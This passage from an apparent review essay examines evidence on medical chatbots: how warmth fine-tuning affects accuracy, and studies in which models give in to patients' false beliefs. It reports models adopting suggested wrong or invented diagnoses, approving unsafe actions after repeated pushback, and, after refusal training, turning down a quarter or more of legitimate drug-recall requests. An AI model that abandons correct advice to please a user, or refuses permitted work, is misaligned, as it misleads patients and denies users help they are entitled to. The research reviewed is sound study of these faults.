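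The gap was smallest at the company that trained its clinicians, where only 14.8% of consultations ended in an antibiotic. The training may have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, was more recent, and covered only colds and bronchitis, for which antibiotics are not indicated. Foster and colleagues found that paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still got more top ratings. This is another hint that good communication can make up for a missing prescription, though paediatricians may also differ from other doctors in other ways.

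Even at that company, consultations without a prescription made up 23% of the total but received 265 of the 396 one-star ratings (67%). A developer who discouraged chatbot answers with low ratings could end up discouraging correct refusals.

Most patients don't seem to resent going without an antibiotic. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome* (2013) studied people in several countries who saw a clinician about a cough, and found that 95% were satisfied. Only those who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied when they didn't get one. Clinicians' impressions of what patients wanted predicted prescribing far more strongly (odds ratio 12.2) than patients' actual hopes did (odds ratio 2.5).

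*What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea* (Wagner, 2024) used randomised experiments in India to test how providers' impressions of what patients want affect treatment. When patients said they wanted oral rehydration solution, providers prescribed it 27 percentage points more often. The belief that patients don't want it explained an estimated 42% of failures to prescribe it, compared with 5% for financial incentives. Fenton and colleagues suspected that doctors harm patients by pleasing them in this way. Some language models also change correct advice when a user objects.

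## Training models to sound warm, and the dispute over its effect on accuracy

Developers can make a chatbot sound kinder by fine-tuning it on sympathetic replies, usually hoping to change only the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained this way made more factual mistakes, including on medical questions. Six months later, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, answered that training on the same kind of conversations does similar damage even without a change in tone. The two teams disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the warmth, and neither measured user satisfaction.

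### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated through a tool called ShareGPT. They sorted the conversations by type of request, such as factual questions, computer code or advice, and drew equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply. They instructed it to write like a close and supportive friend, validate the user's feelings and use "we", while keeping every fact and adding little length. The instructions appear in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

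They trained five models on the warm replies: Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b, and GPT-4o. A number followed by "b" is the model's size in billions of weights.

To score warmth automatically, they used GPT-2, a small and old language model. It estimated how likely a reply would be after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

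$$\text{warmth} = \log \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{a friend, lover, mentor or idol said it})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator said it})}$$

A reply scores zero if it is equally likely in both cases, and above zero if it reads more like something a friend would say. The models' scores rose during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team compared each original model with its version after two passes.

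Shi and colleagues found this score a poor guide to empathy. When they compared pairs of answers to the same question, it matched human raters' choice of the more empathetic answer only 31% of the time. It did worst when one of the answers was short and neutral, perhaps because short texts tend to score higher. But the five models probably did become warmer, because the people Ibrahim and colleagues asked to rate the replies also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

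### What the warm models got wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues used four tests with definite answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a set of 125 disinformation questions covers conspiracy theories and similar claims. The medical test was MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions that Hariprasad also used. Ibrahim's team reworded these questions so that, for example, "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". They took 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The models wrote free-text answers, and GPT-4o marked them against a reference.

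The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the test and the model. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 project page, which shares the paper's title, gives a medical example. Most models recognize the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

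The team also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for instance by saying that nothing seemed to be going right, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Expressing anger or happiness made no clear difference.

The warm models were 11 points worse when the user stated a wrong answer as a belief. In the same analysis, they were 7.6 points worse when the user stated no belief, so the belief added about 3.4 points.

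The table uses the preprint's results to show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after warm training, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | User sad | User states wrong answer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
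| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

All five models got worse in every column, but by very different amounts. On plain questions, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b accounted for almost three quarters of the total loss, while Llama-8b lost almost nothing. Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen-32b, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A developer therefore can't assume a particular model will follow the average.

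The figures in the study's abstract and press release are also higher than its averages. The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, and in the press release Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) said warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". In the table, only Qwen-32b comes close to a 30-point loss in accuracy, and only when a sad user also states a wrong answer. On plain questions, four of the five models lost less than 10 points.

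### Testing other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the training examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on broad knowledge), GSM8K (school maths problems) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%, and the preprint's confidence intervals suggest that this drop was not due to chance.

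Most of the models therefore kept their knowledge, at least when they could choose an answer from a list. Mistral-Small's score did not fall on MMLU, but it fell 15 points on the plain free-text questions.

The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877. Error rates rose by 0.32 points for every 100 fewer characters, so the missing 143 characters would explain only about 0.46 points of the 7.43-point average effect. When the researchers adjusted for length, the effect fell to 6.99 points. This adjustment may be too small, because a warm answer uses some of its characters for sympathy, which leaves less room for medical content than its total length suggests. If that is part of the problem, allowing longer answers might help.

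The warm Llama models also declined fewer of the medical questions, less than 1% compared with about 5% for the original versions. The researchers left these refusals out of the medical scores, so the warm versions' scores include some questions that the originals declined. This difference can't explain the large losses in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, which rarely declined a medical question before or after training.

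In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the rewritten replies direct and unemotional, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these cold replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions tested. The team concludes that warmth, rather than the training process or the conversations, probably caused the warm models' higher error rates.

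### The same training without added warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that this control is incomplete because it lacks a model trained on the same conversations in their ordinary tone. They built a larger version of the ShareGPT data, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three models of about 8 billion weights each (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1). They trained one copy of each model on ChatGPT's original replies, which they treat as neutral, and another on warm rewrites made with a prompt from the earlier study.

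They tested the models on 11 sets of questions, two of them medical. They ran MedQA as a multiple-choice test with 500 questions. For the other set, Medical-o1, the models answered 700 questions in their own words, and GPT-4o compared each final answer with a reference. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test and model | Original model | Neutral training | Warm training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
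| MedQA, Llama | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| MedQA, Qwen | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Medical-o1, Llama | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Medical-o1, Qwen | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Medical-o1, DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Averaged over the six rows, accuracy fell 6.3 points after neutral training and 7.0 points after warm training, so warmth added only 0.7 points to the drop. The margin of error, estimated roughly from the number of questions, is about 2 points either way. Repeating the training could shift the results further, but they make it unlikely that warmth lowered these models' accuracy on medical questions by anything close to 8.6 points.

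Results outside medicine varied more. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points below their neutral versions, while the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points above its neutral version. On TruthfulQA, the warm versions did as well as the neutral ones or slightly better.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between training and testing. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, while most of their tests ask a single question with a definite answer. Adapting to those conversations may make a model worse at answering such questions. Neutral training harmed DeepSeek most, lowering its school maths score by 27 points. Its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. Ordinary chat replies contain no such reasoning, so training on them may have disrupted this behaviour.

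One of the Llama figures is doubtful, because Shi and colleagues give the original model's MedQA score as 0.59 here but 0.55 in their table of prompt results. Its scores on the other ten tests match. If 0.55 is the right baseline, both kinds of training slightly improved Llama's MedQA score.

### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training may have hidden some of the damage that training does. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, so something about the cold replies seems to have helped it. If training on these conversations lowered a model's accuracy by 5 points and learning to be direct raised it by 5, the cold version would look undamaged. Comparing the warm version with the original model would then wrongly attribute to warmth the 5 points that any version of the training would have removed. The GPT-4o comparison has a further weakness, because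 the team trained its cold version at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the weights less.

The neutral control has the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues left ChatGPT's old replies unchanged but had a language model rewrite every warm reply, which may have changed more than the tone. Llama's score on school maths fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after neutral training but was 0.41 after warm training. Warmth is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the rewrites were probably better training examples in some other way, which could have offset some of the harm from warmth.

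Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues did. They used about ten times as many conversations but made one pass through them instead of two, for roughly five times as much training, and their learning rate was twice the rate Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Heavier training gives a model more opportunity to forget what it knew, so a neutral control with only 1,617 conversations might have done much less damage.

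Llama-3.1-8B is the only model used in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. It also lost 8.6 points on MMLU, which looks like the general forgetting that Shi and colleagues describe. Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, had no cold version either. The argument that the training itself didn't cause the losses therefore rests on three larger models that Shi and colleagues didn't test.

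The format of the questions matters less than it first seems to, because neutral training also accounted for nearly all the loss of accuracy on Medical-o1, which required free-text answers. A multiple-choice version of MedQA could fail to show the effect of warmth if warmth mainly affects how a model uses its knowledge in conversation, as appears to have happened with MMLU for Mistral-Small.

For small models that receive a lot of extra training, the training, rather than the warmth, seems to cause most of the loss of accuracy on medical questions. For larger models with lighter training, the cold control is good evidence that style affects accuracy, but it can't separate the harm done by warmth from a benefit of being direct.

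### Asking for warmth in a prompt

A system prompt is a cleaner test than fine-tuning in one respect, because it doesn't change the weights and so can't cause forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o a system prompt with much the same warmth instructions they had used to rewrite the training data. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a wrong answer, by 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

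In Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, the warm prompt lowered Qwen-32b's average accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama-70b's by 4.4. When the user stated a wrong answer and said nothing personal, the prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by 9.3 points and raised Llama-70b's by 0.5.

Shi and colleagues tried the same prompt and seven others on GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama model. The table shows the medical results for six of the eight.

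| Prompt | Llama, MedQA | Llama, Medical-o1 | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, Medical-o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain and concise | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.756 | 0.609 |
| Polite and friendly | 0.560 | 0.439 | 0.762 | 0.611 |
| Caring in every reply | 0.530 | 0.396 | 0.752 | 0.636 |
| Emotional connection first | 0.516 | 0.337 | 0.744 | 0.621 |
| Constant warmth, as a close friend | 0.426 | 0.217 | 0.732 | 0.633 |
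| Warmth for upset users, with rules on accuracy | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.766 | 0.617 |

The prompt for constant warmth halved Llama's score on Medical-o1, from 0.434 to 0.217. The same paper, which defends empathy, reports no loss this large on a medical test from warm training. Mismatched training data can't explain the drop, because the model wasn't trained for warmth in this test. Prompt length is also a poor explanation, because the much shorter instruction to put emotional connection first also lowered the score, while a fairly long prompt with rules on accuracy raised it slightly.

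GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, was hardly affected, losing 2.4 points on MedQA under constant warmth and gaining 2.4 on Medical-o1. Mild friendliness harmed neither model. The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer asks a weak model for a lot of warmth, and it may be negligible for a stronger model with a polite tone. *From Generation to Collaboration* found that strong requests for empathy also lowered factual precision by 13 points when models edited medical replies.

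The scores don't show what the small Llama model did wrong. It may have offered reassurance without giving a diagnosis, or it may have given the wrong one. On MedQA, where the model had to choose from a list, a chatty reply may also have failed to give its choice in a form the marking program could read. Shi and colleagues found the opposite effect in maths, where constant warmth raised Llama's score from 0.390 to 0.646. They suggest that the detailed prompt helped it organize its reasoning. The plain prompt required concise answers, which may have kept it from working through the problems.

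### Matching the tone to the task

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose training a model on questions like those it will face and varying the tone with the subject. They assembled 4,803 examples from ten sources and gave each source a tone. The answers were direct for maths, logic and legal questions, firm for users with mistaken beliefs, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for people seeking emotional support. For comparison, they trained another version of each model on the same questions with warm answers throughout.

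| Test and model | Original model | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, Llama | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| MedQA, Qwen | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Medical-o1, Llama | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Medical-o1, Qwen | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Medical-o1, DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Both versions avoided most of the damage that ShareGPT training had done, but the professional tone didn't improve medical accuracy. On MedQA, the models with matched tone did worse than both the originals and the models that were warm throughout. On Medical-o1, they beat the warm models in two of three cases, by a point or two. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

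Matching the tone helped elsewhere, especially with honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama scored 0.42 with matched tone and 0.27 with constant warmth, though the original model scored 0.50. Qwen improved from 0.31 to 0.51 with matched tone. But Llama's coding score fell from 0.43 to 0.32.

Why the task-based training did less damage is unclear. Shi and colleagues credit the better match between training and testing, which is plausible because the examples included 500 questions from MedQA's own training set. But they also used less than a third as many examples as in the ShareGPT experiment. They mention the smaller number as though it made the result more impressive, but less training would normally cause less forgetting. They didn't train a neutral version on the task-based examples, so this experiment can't separate the effect of tone from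 that of training any better than the earlier study could.

The models trained on task-based examples may also have lost less accuracy because they became less warm than those trained on ShareGPT. On a test of replies to mental health questions, scored from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 points and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Warm training on the task-based examples raised those scores by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. Shi and colleagues consider this test too narrow to rely on, and their own empathy measures mostly show gains from the warm training. Still, a fair test of whether warmth is safe has to compare models that are equally warm.

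### Emotional users and medical answers

A user's emotions can affect medical answers even when the model hasn't been trained to sound warm. Shi and colleagues added a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to questions from ten of their tests. The original Llama model's accuracy on Medical-o1 fell from 0.43 to 0.29 on average. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question. A user who mentions desperation might need that referral, but would still need an answer about their symptoms.

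The emotional sentence's position mattered more than the emotion it expressed. Llama scored 0.42 when the sentence came before the question and 0.17 when it came after. With the emotional sentences, its MedQA score rose slightly from 0.61 to 0.65, so a hospital that tested it only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the problem.

The version that Shi and colleagues trained on warm task-based examples was steadier, with its score falling only from 0.53 to 0.49 on Medical-o1. Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier found that warm training made the same Llama model much more sensitive to sadness. The training examples probably explain the difference, since those used by Shi and colleagues included medical questions with medical answers. But the tests also differed, and Shi and colleagues used only 100 Medical-o1 questions for this experiment.

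### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by having one model rewrite the same set of replies in a warm, a neutral and a cold style, working directly from the original reply each time and keeping all three versions about the same length. They would then train several copies of the same models on each version for the same amount of training, including both small models and larger ones such as Qwen-32b. The difference in accuracy between the models before this training and the neutral models would measure the effect of training itself, and the difference between the neutral and warm models would measure the effect of warmth. Another set of models trained on the unedited ChatGPT replies would show whether the rewriting had improved the data.

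The test questions should be asked with and without emotional remarks and require free-text answers, and doctors should mark a sample of the answers. GPT-4o marked the free-text medical answers in both studies, and the text it was given included their tone as well as their content. In Ibrahim's study, it agreed with the two human markers on 90% and 86% of a sample. That is respectable, but its disagreements could still distort a difference of a few points if it mismarked warm answers more often than cold ones.

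The experiment should also be run on newer models. Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, and Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o, the strongest model in either study, lost only about 4 points on plain questions, so the effect may be smaller in better models. But clinics and small companies may still fine-tune small open models, which are cheap.

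Tone and substance remain hard to adjust separately in newer models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations that weren't specifically medical. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to withhold validation the user should have received. In a smaller test, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this effect on two of four models.

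## Models that give in to a patient's or clinician's false belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, or give in to them, when they are wrong. In medicine, it can make a patient's misunderstanding look like independent advice. Researchers have tested for it by putting false beliefs into questions and by objecting to correct answers. Most models gave in at least sometimes, but the rates varied widely between models and tests.

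### Two names for one drug

Acetaminophen is the drug in Tylenol. A patient who doesn't know this might ask a chatbot to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would point out this kind of mistake or invent a difference between the two.

Researchers chose 50 drugs, each with one generic name and one brand name, and asked five models to write a persuasive letter for each, saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic one instead. The request made no sense because both names refer to the same drug. The models had the knowledge to recognize this, since they had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier work. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nevertheless each wrote all 50 letters, while Llama 3 8B wrote 47 and Llama 3 70B wrote 29.

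The researchers then added two instructions to the request. One allowed the model to refuse, and the other told it to recall, before answering, how the brand and generic names were related. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Plain request | Permission to refuse | Permission and reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 64% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | not given | 62% |
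| Llama 3 70B | 42% | little change | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | little change | at least 66% |

Permission to refuse alone made a large difference to the two bigger GPT models, which suggests that they had been following the instruction to write a letter even though they could recognize the error. With both instructions, they also explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 8B mostly refused without giving the right reason, so a patient would still not learn that Tylenol is acetaminophen. Someone who thinks they are different drugs might take both and overdose.

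The effect of the reminder by itself is less clear. Chen and colleagues report in their results that it helped Llama 3 8B more than most models, but they write in their discussion that it had little effect on that model. They also note that, in practice, a developer would have to know in advance which fact each user had wrong.

Fine-tuning doesn't have that limit. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals, which larger models had written when given both instructions. They then tested the two models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of cases and Llama in 70%. Both models also became much better at refusing similar requests about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general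 than a list of drug names.

However, the training also made the models refuse some sound requests. The researchers wrote 20 such requests, half of them based on real safety recalls by the US drug regulator. The trained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama with only 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models did not become too reluctant, partly because they always explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of sound requests is a serious fault in a tool that people might use to pass on a recall, even if 20 requests give only a rough estimate. All 300 training examples were refusals, so adding some sound requests with helpful answers might have reduced the problem. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the unnecessary refusals.

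### When the patient suggests a diagnosis

Patients' mistaken beliefs are often more plausible than the belief that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe a man with leukaemia whose chatbot supported his false belief that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, and by the time he changed his mind, it was too late to save him.

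The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then free to use in Claude and ChatGPT. In each test, a model read one of 1,391 cases, written as if by the patient, and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and pushed a belief about the cause for three more turns, under instructions not to add any symptoms or test results. The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had invented.

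When the patient suggested the close but wrong diagnosis, models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Less plausible beliefs generally had less effect, but some models accepted even invented diseases. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, adopted invented diseases in 50.0% of conversations, compared with 2.8% for Luna and none for Sonnet 5.

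These figures leave out conversations in which the model dropped its first diagnosis for a third one that the patient had not suggested. When the patient suggested the close wrong diagnosis, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and moved to a third diagnosis in about 26% of all conversations. Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% and moved to a third diagnosis in about 19%.

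Manoranjan and colleagues are right to count the two kinds of change separately. Counting only agreement would make Luna look fairly steady, although a patient who objected would often leave with a different diagnosis for no medical reason. It would also be wrong to count every change as agreement, because some may have causes other than sycophancy. Even when the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions, Luna abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the most confidence.

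Some changes of diagnosis may also be harmless. On the exam-style cases, Luna changed its diagnosis in 33% of conversations after the patient pressed for a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, and Sonnet 5 did so in 23%, yet both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Many of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, or been offset by changes from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. Every model lost accuracy overall, from 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 31.9 for Gemma.

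In one control condition, the patient expressed only mild doubt and named no disease, yet the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. They changed it less often with most of the patients who had their own diagnosis in mind. This may be because a model can check a specific claim against the symptoms but treats vague doubt as a request for a different answer.

The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three types of patient who suggested a diagnosis. The researchers treat this as sycophancy because the patient gave no new clinical information. That is debatable, since their instructions to the model playing this patient described a long illness and visits to many doctors. Given that history, a real doctor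 might reasonably take a rare disease more seriously, though not an invented one.

Further training on medical material seems to make a model less likely to give in. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary version. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to chatbots in their slower "thinking" mode.

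### What repeated pressure does

People also argue with chatbots about what to do. In *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), the patient wants the model to approve something unsafe, such as taking an unsuitable medicine, treating a problem at home or ignoring a warning sign. The benchmark has 600 scripted conversations of five turns each, and a physician checked the safe answer for each conversation. The researchers tested 20 models with four prompts, which produced 240,000 answers. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or unclear.

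| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave the safe answer at first but didn't keep to it. At the third turn, only about 15% of answers were safe, down from 19.9% at the second, and 46.3% were unclear, so the apparent improvement at that turn is misleading.

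Because the patient always used the same arguments in the same order, the table can't show which argument was most persuasive. Personal experience came first, so the jump at the second turn might have followed any objection. Joy and Farhan could have separated the effect of each argument from the effect of its position by shuffling the order.

Many of the unsafe answers included warnings. A model might mention a risk and recommend seeing a doctor, but then explain how to go ahead anyway. The labelling rules counted such answers as unsafe, which is strict but sensible when a patient is looking for permission. The caregivers in Huang's survey wanted disclaimers next to serious advice, but these answers show that unsafe advice can carry a disclaimer too.

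Models gave in most often when patients played down symptoms that needed urgent care. In 91.0% of these conversations, the model gave at least one unsafe answer, compared with 82.1% when patients wanted a medicine or other treatment.

The rate of unsafe answers varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 21.9%, though half of its conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another recent model, gave unsafe answers 66.1% of the time. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the largest Qwen model did worse than the smallest.

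An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the overall rate of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%. The share of safe answers rose only from 25.4% to 34.7%, so about a third of the reduction came from answers that became unclear rather than safe. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer fell from 92.9% to 77.8%, so the instruction often delayed the unsafe answer without preventing it. Giving the model a persona without this instruction made almost no difference.

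Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It delayed GPT-OSS-20B's first unsafe answer by 1.8 turns on average, but the reasoning version of Microsoft's small Phi-4 model gave in sooner than the ordinary version, by 0.4 turns.

### Which cues make a model give in

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) more systematically varied how the user presented a false claim. They wrote a plausible false claim about each of 500 medical questions with known answers. The user could claim to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and could cite no source, one fake source or several. The false claim appeared either in the first question or as an objection after the model had answered correctly. In half of the trials, the system prompt contained the correct answer. They ran every combination ten times on each of five open models, for 1.2 million trials in all.

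The models agreed with the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came in the first question and in 7.0% when it came as an objection. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the researchers objected only when the first answer was correct. SycEval, an earlier study that used questions from the same collection, found the opposite pattern.

Fake sources had different effects depending on when the user cited them.

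| When the false claim came | No source | One fake source | Several fake sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the first question | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| After a correct answer | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.7% |

Citing a source at the start made the claim more persuasive, but citing one in an objection seems to have made the models examine the claim more critically. Two of the models spent a larger share of their reasoning before answering on assessing the user's claim when it came as an objection. Qwen2.5-72B, however, gave in more often when an objection cited one fake source (12.6%) than when it cited none (7.9%).

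The model was also more likely to give in when the user claimed medical expertise. When a user objected to a correct answer, the odds that the model would give in were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson, 2.2 times as high for a medical student and 1.2 times as high for a nurse. Deferring to a physician is often reasonable, but a physician who checks a half-remembered fact with a chatbot needs it to disagree if they have misremembered it.

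Putting the correct answer in the system prompt reduced agreement with the false claim from 3.7% to 1.3% when the claim was in the first question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when it was an objection. So a hospital can't rely on giving a chatbot the right guideline to look up, because the model may still agree with a user who disputes it.

Models also gave in more often on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk (16.6%, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other types of question). The same model would therefore look far more sycophantic on a test with many such questions.

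Differences between tests can be even larger, so a single "sycophancy rate" for a model means little without a description of the test. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to only 0.4% of objections in the trials by Ping and colleagues, while Joy and Farhan labelled 34.9% of its answers unsafe. The user in Ping's trials objected once to a medical fact, whereas the user in Joy and Farhan's test argued for four turns about what to do, and conditional permission counted as giving in. GPT-OSS-120B also judged the answers in Ping's study, including its own, though its labels generally agreed well with those of two human raters.

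In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly ten models changed their answers. The models were given 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions that called for a yes, no or maybe. The user then objected four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open doubt about the AI. The table shows what share of their first answers some of the models kept.

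| Model | Cases, after mild confusion | Cases, after four objections | Yes/no/maybe questions, after four objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 91.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

Almost every model changed its answer more readily on the short questions, perhaps because a one-word answer leaves no room to qualify or defend it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, although the researchers write that the pattern held for all ten models. The Claude models did worst on the diagnostic cases, often changing their answer when the user merely sounded confused. This may be partly because the researchers limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens but left the other models at their default limits.

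In a later test by Manoranjan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its diagnosis less often than any other model. It may be steadier than the earlier version, but the two teams used different cases and objections, so comparing their results can't prove it. A company's rank in one test may not hold for its next model.

On the short questions, most models abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 dropped 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently, but hedging could also explain the gap. They noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it. If many of those answers were wrong, the models would drop wrong answers less often simply because "maybe" is hard to argue against. GPT-4.1 fits this explanation, as it had the lowest initial accuracy (40%) and the largest relative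 gap.

The researchers also compared the wording of replies and found that all the models used polite phrases such as "You raise a valid point". The steadier Gemini models tended to continue with "but" and a reason for keeping their answer, while the Claude models tended to continue with "and" and then change theirs. The researchers did not test whether teaching a model the "but" pattern would make it steadier. If it did, a model could acknowledge a patient's concern without giving up the correct advice.

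Even asking a question in negative rather than positive terms can affect the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The positive and negative versions led to the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive version twice.

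The models were therefore inconsistent even when the question stayed the same, and negative wording added only about 4 points to that inconsistency. The increase was 7.7 points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, compared with 3.0 for single questions. The models were no more sensitive to wording in plain language than in technical language. Some paired questions also differ in meaning. For example, one version asks for studies showing that a treatment is good and the other asks for studies showing that it is harmful, so different answers could both be right.

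### Whether users like the agreeing answer

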